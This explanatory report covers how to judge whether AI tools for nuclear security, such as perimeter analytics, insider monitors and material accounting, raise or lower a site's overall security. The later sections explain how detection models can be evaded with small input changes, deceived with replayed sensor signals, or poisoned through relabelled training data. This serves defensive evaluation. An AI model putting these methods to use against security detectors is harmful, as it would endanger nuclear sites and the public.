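# How to check that AI tools built for nuclear security do not create new security risks

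## What does nuclear security protect, and which AI tools are built for it?

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to malicious acts that involve nuclear or other radioactive material, or the facilities that hold it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and illegal transfer among those acts. National governments are responsible for nuclear security, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Security of Nuclear Facilities and Material*, an industry reference page. The people who run reactors, fuel plants, stores and transports do much of the daily work. Laboratories and companies now build artificial intelligence (AI) tools for that work, such as software that detects intruders from sensor signals, matches faces at a door or flags unusual entries in uranium records.

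Nuclear safety and nuclear security share some equipment and the same aim, which the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security* (2023) gives as protecting people, property and the environment from radiation. Safety deals with accidents, whereas security assumes an opponent. In 2014, for example, somebody sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium by draining the lubricating oil from its turbine. If a failed seal had emptied the same tank, engineers would have treated it as a fault to repair. The difference matters when testing software because a saboteur, unlike a worn seal, may adapt to get past an alarm.

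International safeguards are the checks by which inspectors verify that a state uses its nuclear material for peaceful purposes. In safeguards the possible wrongdoer is the state itself, whereas security concerns non-state groups and other malicious actors (Kim, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards*). Safeguards also provide one of the clearest examples of AI in real use. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, have begun using a tool that cuts the surveillance events needing close review from 700 in six months to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The Centre adds that the tool still catches everything that matters, but gives no test figures to support this. The result does not carry over to guarding a site's perimeter, because Euratom's inspectors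 review recorded footage in Luxembourg, while a guard has only minutes to respond.

### How a site protects itself

A physical protection system detects intruders, delays them and responds to them. Detection requires a sensor to raise an alarm and a person to find out what set it off, usually by looking at a camera image. Walls, locks and vaults delay the intruder, and guards respond. The system works only if the guards can arrive before the intruder gets through the barriers that remain when the alarm sounds, so a late alarm can be as useless as no alarm.

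Fences do less to stop insiders, who already have permission to enter. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) quotes an earlier judgement that insiders carried out or helped with virtually every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known. Operators therefore check backgrounds, limit who may enter which room, and watch for drunkenness, exhaustion or a change in conduct. They also keep accounts of the nuclear material, recording each movement and looking for discrepancies. Good accounts can expose someone who steals small amounts over months without setting off a fence alarm.

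Computer security covers two kinds of network. Office systems hold email and personnel files, while operational technology monitors and controls pumps, valves and other equipment. Plants usually keep the two apart, which is called an air gap. Malware that got into India's Kudankulam plant in 2019 reached only the administrative network, according to a June 2026 report by NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. An air gap can fail if somebody carries an infected device across it. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, got into the isolated controllers at an Iranian enrichment plant and physically damaged machinery. The World Nuclear Association says that no cyberattack on a reactor's information and control system has yet compromised safety.

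### Classifiers and their two kinds of error

Most of the AI tools in this field contain a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "person" and "animal", or "normal" and "unusual". Typically it computes a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Developers supply training data, a collection of past examples, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit the examples, so nobody has to write the sorting rules by hand. In one method, people label each example, for instance marking pictures of drones as drones. In another, called anomaly detection, developers give the classifier unlabelled readings from ordinary operation, and it then flags whatever departs from them.

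Eggers and Sample (2020) point out in *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* that developers assume the training data include everything the model will have to interpret in use. This assumption is hard to meet in nuclear security because real thefts and sabotage are so rare. Developers have almost no real examples of what the tool is meant to detect, so they must use staged or synthetic ones.

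A classifier can flag something harmless (a false alarm) or miss a real threat (a missed detection). A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each error occurs. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States trained software to recognise the same vehicle from different angles, including from drones, to help trace illicit shipments of nuclear material. They tested it on 10,000 pairs of images, half of them true matches, and it was right more than 97% of the time, according to Gadget's *AI detects illicit vehicle activity*. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles pass a camera, one of them is the wanted truck, and the software wrongly matches 3% of the rest. Officers would get about 300 false matches and probably the right one. Baweja and colleagues point out that, for insiders too, a high classification rate can still fail when the event is very rare.

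Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. US border officials saw a similar trade-off in trials of new radiation monitors for cargo. The new monitors gave more nuisance alarms (false alarms with an innocent physical cause, such as the natural radioactivity of some consumer goods) than existing ones, and the officials partly blamed a requirement to detect threats they considered improbable.

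### The tools and how far each has got

The table lists the main kinds of tool. Its entries on the security of people and material largely follow the catalogue by Baweja and colleagues, who want a human to check the output in nearly every case. Biometric doors are a partial exception because the lock has to open or stay shut at once.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
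| Video analytics and sensor fusion | Signals from cameras, radar and fence sensors | An alert | Alarm-station operator, then guards |
| Biometric access | A face image or fingerprint, and a register of authorised staff | Match or no match | The lock, with guards for disputed cases |
| Insider monitoring | Badge records, network logs, video, background files | An alert or a risk score | Security and personnel staff |
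| Material accounting | Records of material transactions and movements | A flag on an unusual pattern | Material accounting staff |
| Radiation detection | Readings from a vehicle or container | An alarm or clearance | An officer with a handheld detector |
| Network defence | Network traffic, sometimes readings from plant equipment | An alert, sometimes with the type of attack | Computer security staff |
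| Document assistants | A question and a store of documents | A summary or relevant passages | Whoever asked |
| Weapons-query classifiers | A conversation with a language model | A label, harmless or concerning | The AI company, by automatic block or human review |

AI tools for radiation detection have the strongest record of use, though that record comes from seaports. The trade outlet HSToday, covering a review by the US Government Accountability Office, reported that customs officials had added machine-learning software to at least 60 portal monitors, and that the software had cut nuisance alarms tenfold at one port. These figures date from 2022 and come from the officials who run the monitors. The tenfold cut is an improvement if the monitors still detect smuggled material as often as before, but the figure doesn't show whether they do.

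Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has published unusually specific results for perimeter security. Its Deliberate Motion Analytics combines several sensors and searches their signals for purposeful movement, to distinguish an intruder from weather, foliage and a rattling fence. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026), a slide presentation on small modular reactors (SMRs) and microreactors, describes trials in which people walked, ran, crawled on hands and knees, and crawled on their bellies towards a site, 35 times each. The system detected every attempt. The slides report that 35 detections in 35 attempts show, with 95% confidence, a true detection rate of at least 92%. A system that detects 92% of intruders would still detect 35 in a row about one time in twenty. The team collected nuisance alarms for only 28 hours in that trial, too short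 to cover a change of season. A further series at a mock small-reactor site included 576 tests.

The same software did less well against drones. The team paired each of three commercial radars with a radio-frequency detector and tested the pairings across 95 flights. Nuisance alarms from one radar fell from 509 a day to 4, but its detection rate rose only from 54% to 67%. The best pairing had a detection rate of 88%. As of April 2026 the system was still a prototype. A vulnerability assessment was due in June, and Russell had yet to seek acceptance by regulators and planned to commercialise the system in September 2028.

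Several companies sell video analytics and biometric access systems, and nuclear sites face no technical barrier to buying them, but that does not show that the systems perform well there. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) reports the views of 15 specialists from US national laboratories. One had led an evaluation of commercial video products against simulated intrusions at a fenced perimeter, and warned that comparing true and false alarm rates across products requires a careful method. Vendors also announce combined systems, such as the platform with AI monitoring, drones and cyber defence that The Nuclear Company, a US firm, launched in May 2026 (World Nuclear News, *The Nuclear Company launches nuclear-specific security platform*). The launch should not count as evidence that any plant uses the platform.

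Commercial software for monitoring insiders already looks for unusual logins and data transfers, and the US government's reformed clearance process relies on automated checks that continue throughout a person's employment. Scoring someone's overall trustworthiness is much less reliable. Baweja and colleagues call its performance a "potentially insurmountable" obstacle because so little data exist, and they say nobody should use AI to predict who will become an insider threat. AI tools for material accounting are mostly at the research stage. Analysts have tried clustering methods on transaction records, and the IAEA generates synthetic accounting data for training and for outside researchers.

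Researchers are testing AI tools for network defence. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) tests machine-learning detection on operating data from METL, a liquid-sodium test facility at Argonne National Laboratory. According to the paper, nuclear facilities still rely mainly on guarded network boundaries, signatures of known malware and air gaps. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025) tests a classifier at a working reactor. *Securing Radiation Detection Systems with an Efficient TinyML-Based IDS for Edge Devices* (2025) presents an intrusion detector that protects radiation-monitoring equipment and is small enough to run on it.

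The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California uses a document assistant to search its records, but for operations rather than security. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* repeats the claim that it is the first generative AI installed on site at a US nuclear plant. Generative AI produces new text or images, and large language models (LLMs) are the kind that produces text. The laboratory specialists disagreed about using LLMs for security. Some saw a use in summarising incident reports and regulations or in writing exercise scenarios, others worried about invented facts, and one told Baweja and colleagues, "I see no clear use case for LLMs at this point."

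Classifiers for weapons queries are meant to stop a language model from helping someone build a weapon, not to protect a particular site. Anthropic has deployed one on its Claude models.

In 2020, Eggers and Sample described the use of AI in nuclear security as limited. There is still little public evidence that nuclear plants routinely use AI to secure fences and doors or to guard against insiders. But operators keep their security arrangements secret, and some may use AI more than they disclose.

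### Three ways a protective tool can reduce security

An AI tool that does well in trials may still make a site less secure, because an adversary can attack the tool, someone can misuse it, or staff can rely on it for more than it can do.

Any new system adds to the attack surface, the set of points where an adversary could influence the system, enter it or extract information from it. For AI, these points include the training data and sensor inputs as well as the computers. Baweja and colleagues give the example of material accounting software, which a thief might tamper with to hide a diversion or trigger false alarms. After enough false alarms, staff could start to dismiss real ones.

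People can misuse a tool that has no faults. Software that monitors employees has to store a lot of information about them, including where they go and what they do on the network. A manager could use it against a colleague out of spite. An insider with access could study which actions raise an alert and plan to avoid them.

Relying on a tool for more than it can do can cause harm even when nobody tampers with it or abuses their access. Baweja and colleagues cite a large body of evidence that people tend to trust automated outputs even when they are wrong. A behaviour monitor registers only what its sensors can observe. A supervisor who has known someone for ten years may notice more, provided the site still expects supervisors to look. Reliance on a tool can also lead a site to leave out hardware that people may need. Sandia estimates that its perimeter design would cost 40% less than a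 traditional one. The design leaves out perimeter lighting, which the software does not need to detect an intruder, but Russell notes that the guards may still need it.

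## How can one tell whether an AI tool makes a site more secure overall?

A tool's net security effect is the change in the site's security after counting the tool's benefits, its new weaknesses and the loss of any older measures it replaces. To estimate it, an evaluator has to compare the whole site with and without the tool, because the operator may change other security measures when installing it. For example, an operator who installs video analytics may cancel a foot patrol, stop repairing an old fence sensor or move an officer out of the alarm station. If the patrol used to catch intruders whom the software misses, testing only the software will not show that the site has lost that protection.

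*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2022), a draft of guidance that the IAEA published in 2025, applies the same principle to fences, cameras and guards. It says evaluators should consider how the elements work together "rather than regarding each element separately".

A fair comparison is between the site with the tool and the site the operator would have without it, which may differ from the site as it stands today. If the operator would otherwise spend the money on two more guards, the site without the tool should include them. The site with the tool should be the one that staff will actually run, where people get used to the software and may stop checking its output.

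Adding protection can also backfire even when the operator removes no existing safeguards. Scott Sagan argued this about guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, after the September 2001 attacks prompted calls for more guards at US nuclear facilities. He gave three reasons: one fault can defeat several safeguards at once (common-mode error), each guard may leave the work to the others (social shirking), and people who feel protected may take bigger risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of the three reasons, including common-mode error, although a simulation can't show how often this happens at real plants. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments only prove that a site must think carefully about how many guards to have,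 and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. An AI tool might likewise help or backfire, and finding out which requires measuring the security of the whole site.

### System effectiveness

The standard measure for physical protection is:

system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means enough guards reach the attackers in time to make them stop and fight. Neutralisation means the guards then kill the attackers, capture them or make them flee. These definitions come from *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), a Sandia training text.

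The probability of interruption depends on whether and when an alarm sounds. Suppose a saboteur has to climb a fence, cross a yard (one minute), break through a door (two minutes) and disable a pump (four minutes), and guards need five minutes to arrive. An alarm at the fence leaves seven minutes, one when he starts on the door leaves six, and one when he reaches the pump leaves only four, which is too late. The door is therefore the critical detection point, the last place where detection gives the guards enough time. If the fence sensor detects 50% of intruders and the door sensor detects 60%, 0.50 × 0.40 = 20% of intruders get past both, so the probability of interruption is 0.80. If the guards win 90% of the fights, system effectiveness is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

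Even if an AI camera in the pump room spotted every intruder, system effectiveness would stay at 0.72, because the alarm would come too late. Software that raised detection at the fence from 50% to 87.5% would increase the probability of interruption to 0.95 and system effectiveness to about 0.86.

The IAEA draft calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probability that a sensor senses the intruder by the probability that someone correctly assesses the alarm. A tool can therefore improve sensing and still reduce detection. For example, a tool might sense 95% of intruders but produce so many false alarms that operators recognise only 80% of the real ones, so that 76% of intruders are detected. With an older sensor that senses 85% of intruders, and operators who recognise 95% of its real alarms, 81% are detected.

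A typical site has hundreds of possible routes to a target. Matter scores the site by the route where security is least effective. If effectiveness is 0.72 over the fence and 0.60 through the loading bay, the site scores 0.60, and better software at the fence will not raise that score.

The measure has several limits:

- It describes what happens once an attack begins, and gives no indication of how likely an attack is.
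- Multiplying the two sensors' chances of missing is correct only if they fail independently.
- The numbers must come from the site in question. Path-analysis software supplies representative values for common sensors and barriers, but Matter warns analysts not to rely on them.
- Analysts have to assess insiders separately, both acting alone and helping outsiders.

Matter's slides also call one shortcut for applying the formula "now-discredited". The analyst calculates interruption with a simple model and neutralisation with a cruder one, then multiplies the results. The course used this shortcut because students had little time. In practice, analysts write a detailed scenario of who does what and when, then estimate effectiveness from simulations and mock attacks. An evaluator of an AI tool should do the same, and use the multiplication mainly to see which part of the defence the tool affects.

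The IAEA draft covers some combined cyber and physical attacks but leaves the evaluation of computer security to other documents. This matters for AI tools because an attack on a site's physical defences may begin on its computer network. *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* (MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, 2013) describes blended attacks, in which an adversary works in one domain to weaken protection in the other. *Comparison of two methods to quantify cyber and physical security effectiveness* (Wyss) had already identified a need to model how the computers that run physical security equipment affect the system's overall effectiveness.

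### When some attackers can defeat the model

In the earlier example, the site's probability of timely detection is 0.80. The operator now installs an AI tool that screens alarms from the fence and the door and discards those it classes as harmless. Because the tool removes most nuisance alarms, the operator can make the sensors more sensitive, and the probability of timely detection rises to 0.95 against attackers who cannot defeat the model. Other attackers know how to make the model class the alarms they trigger as harmless, using methods the next section covers. Against them, the probability falls to 0.50 because the tool discards alarms that a person would previously have seen.

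Let q be the share of attackers who can defeat the model. Average detection with the tool is:

0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.50 × q = 0.95 − 0.45q

If one attacker in ten can defeat the model, the average is 0.905, above the old 0.80. If half can, it is 0.725. If q is the share of attackers who can defeat the model, the two sites are equal when 0.95 − 0.45q = 0.80, so the tool makes the site worse on average once q exceeds 1/3. If the guards fight both kinds of attacker equally well, their 90% chance of winning multiplies both sides of the comparison and doesn't change this threshold.

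The same calculation works for any tool that helps against some attackers and hurts against others. The break-even share is the gain divided by the gain plus the loss, here 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30), or about 33%. If the operator kept enough of the old arrangement to hold detection at 0.70 against attackers who can defeat the model, the loss would shrink to 0.10 and the break-even share would rise to 60%.

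An average makes sense if q is stable, as it might be for opportunistic thieves who know nothing about the site's software. But a strategic adversary studies the defence before choosing a method. If a way of fooling the model leaks from the supplier or appears online, q can rise from almost zero to almost 100%. Attackers may also need less skill. Lackner and Zarka (2026), in *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies*, a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), write that AI systems that generate code give less capable attackers new opportunities to create malware.

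Against such an adversary, the evaluator should compare the worst cases. The lowest detection figure is 0.50 with the tool and 0.80 without it, so the tool fails this comparison even if only one attacker in a hundred can currently defeat the model. Matter's weakest-link rule is based on similar reasoning, which is that a planner who can choose between routes will look for the easiest one.

The comparison is fair only if the old site faces the same attackers. Someone who can fool a model might also know how to beat the old sensors. If that attacker would get past the old sensors 60% of the time, the old site's worst case is 0.40, and the tool improves it to 0.50. A trial that tests the new software against experts but the old sensors against ordinary intruders would make the software look worse than it is. The choice of adversary can also bias the result in the tool's favour. Evaluators work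 from the design basis threat, the official description of the adversaries a facility must withstand. If that description includes nobody who could fool a model, evaluators will calculate a worst case of 0.95 with the tool, even if the model is easy to fool.

If operators judge a tool by its worst case, they might reject one that would have stopped many clumsy intruders because of one expert who never comes. That seems justified for a store of weapons-usable material, where one successful attack could be catastrophic, but it is harder to justify for an outer car park. Operators can often avoid the choice by changing how the tool works. If the software ranks alarms instead of discarding them, and people still check those at the bottom of the list, an attacker who fools it gains much less, although the operator has to pay people to do the checking.

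### Layers that fail together

Sites use several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of intruders. The chance that both miss an intruder is the chance that the first layer misses, multiplied by the chance that the second misses when the first has missed. If the layers fail independently, this is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%.

Now suppose that both layers are programs reading the same camera feed, and that every miss happens because an intruder has replaced the feed with an old recording. Both programs then miss the same intruders, so the pair misses 10% of them, ten times as many as the operator expected, and the second program catches no one the first didn't. If the programs are only partly dependent, and the second misses half of the intruders that the first misses, the pair misses 5%. These figures assume that each program alone misses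 10%, but an attacker who can corrupt the feed at will may push both programs' miss rates much higher.

Adding human review doesn't necessarily add an independent layer. Lackner and Zarka describe an attacker who takes data from a plant's connected devices, alters it and feeds it back, which could mislead both the operators and the AI. A guard who checks an alarm on the same screen that the software reads could be misled in the same way. Walking to the fence avoids this problem but takes longer. Lackner and Zarka add that human review may not be an adequate control when a decision has to be made within moments, even if the reviewers are well trained.

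An evaluator can look for shared failures by tracing each layer's inputs back to their source. Two seemingly separate tools may depend on the same camera, network switch or clock. Even if they use different cameras, they may share an underlying model or training data, so one method of attack may defeat both. The evaluator can then corrupt each shared input in a trial and count how many layers stop working.

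Established security organisations can overlook these links. A committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed security at sites that hold US nuclear weapons and large quantities of weapons-usable material. Its report, *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011), lists "the interactions and dependencies among security countermeasures" as one of the system's main shortcomings. The public version omits the detailed findings because the committee judged them too sensitive, so outsiders cannot see which dependencies caused concern.

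### False alarms when real insiders are rare

Insider monitoring has the same problem as the search for one wanted truck among 10,000 vehicles. Suppose a company employs 5,000 people, one of whom is planning a theft. A monitoring tool flags 95% of real insiders (its sensitivity) and 1% of everyone else (its false-alarm rate).

| | Number of people | Expected alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a theft | 1 | 0.95 |
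| Innocent | 4,999 | about 50 |
| Total | 5,000 | about 51 |

Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real insider. Here it is 0.95 / (0.95 + 49.99), or about 1.9%. If the company ran the tool every month, security staff would face about 600 false alerts a year, perhaps for the same 50 innocent people each month.

Catching more insiders would barely improve precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Even if the tool caught every insider, precision would be only 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 16%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the tool could wrongly flag only about one in 5,300 innocent people.

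Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion for software that detects intruders on computer networks. He assumed a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson believed that a security officer who received so few true alarms would soon learn to ignore them all, but he didn't present this as an experimental result. The arithmetic applies equally to a modern classifier, however the officer reacts.

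A tool with 1.9% precision can still be useful. It narrows 5,000 people to about 51, and a flagged person is about 93 times as likely as the average employee to be the insider. If staff can check 51 people quickly and discreetly, using information that the tool didn't use, the list may be worth having. If each inquiry takes ten hours, one round takes about 510 hours, and the evaluator has to ask what the security team would otherwise have done with that time, such as inspecting material stores or talking to supervisors. Repeated suspicion may also discourage the 50 innocent people from reporting their own mistakes or a colleague's odd behaviour.

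### Counting the cost of protecting the tool

An operator may also have to buy new protection for the tool itself. AI tools may depend for input on Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are sensors and other equipment that exchange data over a network. In a report written after an October 2025 VCDNP workshop of 20 technical experts and regulators, Lackner and Zarka recommend that any cost-benefit assessment of AI and IoT devices include the physical and cyber security measures needed to keep the site secure while it uses them.

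An AI tool can add a lot of security work. A plant that goes from hundreds of connected devices to thousands or tens of thousands has to secure each one, and some arrive with weak or widely known default passwords. Data about the plant may need encryption, and national law may forbid the operator from sending it to a data centre abroad. Someone has to check where the training data came from, whether the model works in abnormal conditions, and whether anyone has tampered with the data or the model. Staff also need training to recognise when the output is wrong.

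Lackner and Zarka expect these costs to differ between old and new plants. Most operating reactors date from the 1970s and 1980s, and their designers did not plan for networks of sensors. New designs can include the protection from the start, but even a new plant may contain old technology. Reactors built between 1976 and 2009 took an average of 92 months to construct, and the design of Barakah-4 in the United Arab Emirates was more than 30 years old when the unit entered service in 2024. By the time a plant opens, the supplier of a digital component may have stopped supporting it or gone out of business. Even operators who don't want networked equipment may end up with it, because replacement parts increasingly come with network functions that the operator cannot always switch off.

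The recommendation is sound, but the report contains no worked assessment and does not price the measures it lists. It explains what an operator should include but gives no method for weighing a saving in wages against a drop in detection. An operator could hold security constant and compare costs. The alarm-screening tool from the earlier example saves money because people no longer look at every alarm. If the operator has to pay people to look at the discarded alarms to bring the worst case back to 0.80, much of the saving disappears, and the operator can see whether any is left. The operator could also hold the budget constant and compare security, assuming that the site without the tool spends the same money on other measures. Both comparisons show when a tool seems cheap only because the cost of protecting it was left out.

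### Can anyone know these probabilities?

Serious attacks on nuclear sites are so rare that any probability attached to them may be a guess. At the direction of Congress, the agency in charge of the weapons sites asked a National Research Council committee whether it should use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different chains of events are and what harm they would cause. The committee advised against using it to design security at those sites. It said this was mainly because nobody has a comprehensive basis for defining the strategies that a "malicious, creative, and deliberate adversary" might use, or how likely each one is.

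This is a strong argument against claiming that a tool reduces the annual risk of theft by a specific figure, such as 12%. System effectiveness avoids part of the difficulty because it assumes that an attack has begun. Evaluators can measure some of its inputs, for example by sending people over a fence hundreds of times, as Sandia did in its 576 tests at a mock reactor site, or by timing guards on their way to a door. The IAEA draft allows models where a test would be too dangerous or expensive, and expert judgement where data are scarce and no effective test exists.

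The guards' chance of winning is much harder to measure. Each US nuclear plant faces a mock attack about once every three years, according to *Nuclear Plant Security* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Participants now use laser guns instead of shouting "Bang!", which makes each result more reliable, but each site still has few results. If guards win three mock attacks out of three, their true success rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Any real site would struggle to justify the 0.90 in the example above from exercises alone. However, a comparison of two sites with the same guards depends much less on the guards' chance of winning than a claim about the security of either site does.

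Some conclusions also hold without a reliable estimate of the unknown quantity. A company with 5,000 employees can't know how many are planning a theft, but it can measure the false-alarm rate on its ordinary staff. At a rate of 1%, it will get about 50 false alerts whether it has no insiders or five. Even with five, under 9% of alerts would point to a real insider. Similarly, for the break-even calculation, an evaluator only needs to know whether the share of attackers who can defeat the model is safely below one third. If well-informed people's estimates range from 5% to 60%, the average cannot justify the tool, and the operator should change the design until the share matters less. The share doesn't matter if the tool does at least as well as the old arrangement against every kind of attacker.

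The objection still applies to the worst case. Evaluators can find the lowest detection figure only among the attacks they have thought of and tried, so the true worst case may be lower. An AI tool makes this problem worse because people have had decades to learn how intruders beat fences and much less time to learn how they beat a particular model. The committee still recommended structured study of the whole system, with scenarios that take the adversary's point of view and creative techniques for inventing new ones. An operator who follows that advice should treat 0.50 as the lowest figure found so far and repeat the comparison when someone finds a new way to fool the model.

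## How can an AI detection tool be deceived or corrupted?

An adversary can alter or steal something different at each stage of a detection model's life, starting long before the model is in use. To build software that detects intruders in camera images of a fence, for example, developers collect and label images, train a model on them and deliver it to the site. The model then classifies live images until the supplier updates it, perhaps using new images from the same fence.

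| Stage | What an adversary could alter | What an adversary could steal |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Recordings, labels, or the simulator that generates synthetic examples | Recordings that reveal the site's layout and routines |
| Training | The training set, the training program, or an existing model that developers start from | The training data or the finished model |
| Delivery | The model file or the software libraries it needs | A copy of the model |
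| Operation | The scene in front of the sensor, or the signal on its way to the model | Outputs that help to build a copy or to infer the training data |
| Updating | New training data, the replacement model or the alarm threshold | The new version, and clues to what the old one missed |

An ordinary cyberattack often stops software from working, whereas an attack on an AI model may leave it appearing to work normally. Sample and Eggers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections*, compare two attacks on AI software that controls access. One makes the software fail, and the other makes it accept an adversary as an employee. Staff will probably notice the failure, but they may not notice that the software has admitted an adversary.

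### Evasion

Evasion means altering what a deployed model observes so that it gives the wrong output. Call the input x, which might be an image or a list of sensor readings, and call the model's output f(x). The adversary looks for a change d such that:

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), where the size of d is at most ε

The limit ε (epsilon) is the largest change the definition permits. An intruder usually wants f(x) to be "person" and f(x + d) to be "no person". Someone who wants to wear down the guards might try to cause the opposite error, a false alarm.

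For images, researchers often measure d by the largest change to any pixel. Eggers and Sample reproduce an example in which changing every pixel by 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes an image-recognition program misclassify a picture. On a screen with 256 levels of brightness, that change is little more than one level.

Tiny changes to an image's pixels can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds the results and raises an alert if the total exceeds 3. An image of an intruder scores 6. Changing one pixel by 0.005 moves the score by only 0.0005, but changing every pixel by that amount in the direction that lowers the score brings it down to 1, and the model raises no alert. Small changes can also accumulate in neural networks, the more complicated, layered models used in most modern image software.

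To work out which way to change each pixel, the adversary has to know the model or learn about it by submitting inputs and watching the outputs. The adversary also needs a way to make the change. Breaking into the connection between a camera and the model allows them to alter individual pixels. An adversary outside the fence can alter only the scene, for example with clothing or an object, and the alteration has to work at different distances, angles and light levels.

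Researchers have misled AI tools by altering radiation and X-ray data. A gamma-ray spectrum records how many photons a detector counts at each energy, and the pattern identifies the radioactive material. *Application of adversarial learning for identification of radionuclides in gamma-ray spectra* reports that small changes to the data can mislead neural networks that read these patterns. At a border, such an error could make smuggled material look innocent. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) used 30,000 computed tomography (CT) X-ray images to test software that locates a test object in scans. As the changes to the images grew larger, the predicted position moved further from the true one. This software is for choosing scanner settings, not for security screening, and the study altered digital images rather than physical objects.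 *X-Adv* (2023) studied physical attacks on X-ray security inspection and described its work as the first step in this area.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. It helps mainly against the kinds of alteration the developers included, so an attacker who learns about the defence may look for another kind.

### What counts as a small change?

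The size limit makes sense for images because it roughly separates changes a person would miss from those they would notice. Insider monitors work on tables of logins, file transfers and badge records, where the same limit may mean very little. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely examined whether assumptions from image research carry over to such security data. An employee can choose when to log in, but usually can't make half a login or erase the record of one. A test of an insider monitor should therefore limit the adversary to actions an employee could really take, including those that make a large numerical difference.

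The result of a test can depend on which changes the tester lets an attacker make. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) tested a classifier that helps to align equipment in a particle accelerator. A naive model of the possible changes made the classifier look much less robust than it was. Some attacks also worked only because the testing software left out a step that the real system applies to its signals. A test can also overstate robustness. A team that permits only invisible changes to pixels may declare a camera robust, even though a real intruder could carry a large sheet of cardboard.

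A second detector might notice that someone has tampered with the input, but the evidence is mixed. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a system that detects jamming of industrial wireless networks by combining a classifier with a separate check for unfamiliar signals. Under the strongest attack on the classifier, fewer than 2.2% of the samples were labelled harmless, and the alterations that misled the classifier set off the separate check. Attacks that targeted both parts at once were less effective against each.

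*Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) had a different result with particle physics data. The team kept its alterations within the measurement uncertainty, and a second classifier trained to tell altered data from the originals did about as well as chance. These results don't contradict each other, since the data and the permitted changes differed. But radiation measurements also have substantial uncertainty, so an operator should not assume that a tampering detector that worked on radio signals will work on them.

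### Falsified signals

An adversary who controls the connection between sensor and model does not need to keep the change small and can replace the whole signal with a recording from a quiet night. The model may then classify its input correctly, even though the input no longer describes the site. *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026), a VCDNP paper on connected industrial sensors, describes a scenario in which an attacker lowers the reported temperature or pressure inside a reactor's containment during an emergency. The operators see normal values and delay the emergency cooling.

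Comparing a signal with related ones can reveal that it has been falsified. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) uses recordings from the PUR-1 research reactor, with normal data from 33 periods of operation over a year, averaging about an hour and a half each. In one test, the team falsified the neutron counts to show the reactor shutting down, while the control rod positions and other signals still indicated steady high power. In other tests, the team falsified two or five signals. They also included nine rapid but genuine changes in power, because a detector that flags every unusual event would give a false alarm whenever operators start the reactor. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) addresses how to find which reactor signals an attacker has replaced with old recordings.

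These studies use nuclear data, but the researchers falsified the signals themselves. The same principle applies to a fence. If a vibration sensor registers someone climbing while the camera shows an empty fence, the contradiction is a reason to send a guard. An adversary who controls both signals can make them agree, so the check depends on how well the two systems are separated.

### Poisoning

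Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. It changes the model itself, whereas evasion changes only the input. The site then runs the altered model, which may make the same mistake every day until somebody retrains it.

Suppose a material-accounting model learns how far monthly measurements usually differ from the books. The differences average zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 10 grams. The model flags any loss of more than three standard deviations, or 30 grams. If somebody corrupts the old records so that the standard deviation appears to be 20 grams, the limit rises to 60 grams, and a monthly loss of 50 grams no longer raises a flag. Even without an attack on the software, the model can learn to treat thefts as normal if an employee is already taking material when the developers collect their "normal" data.

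When real threats are rare, an adversary can weaken a detection model by corrupting only a few training labels. If 50 of 10,000 labelled examples show threats, an adversary who relabels 25 of those 50 as harmless changes only 0.25% of the data but half of the threat examples. Even if the resulting model misses half of all threats, its overall accuracy on similar data may fall by only 0.25 percentage points.

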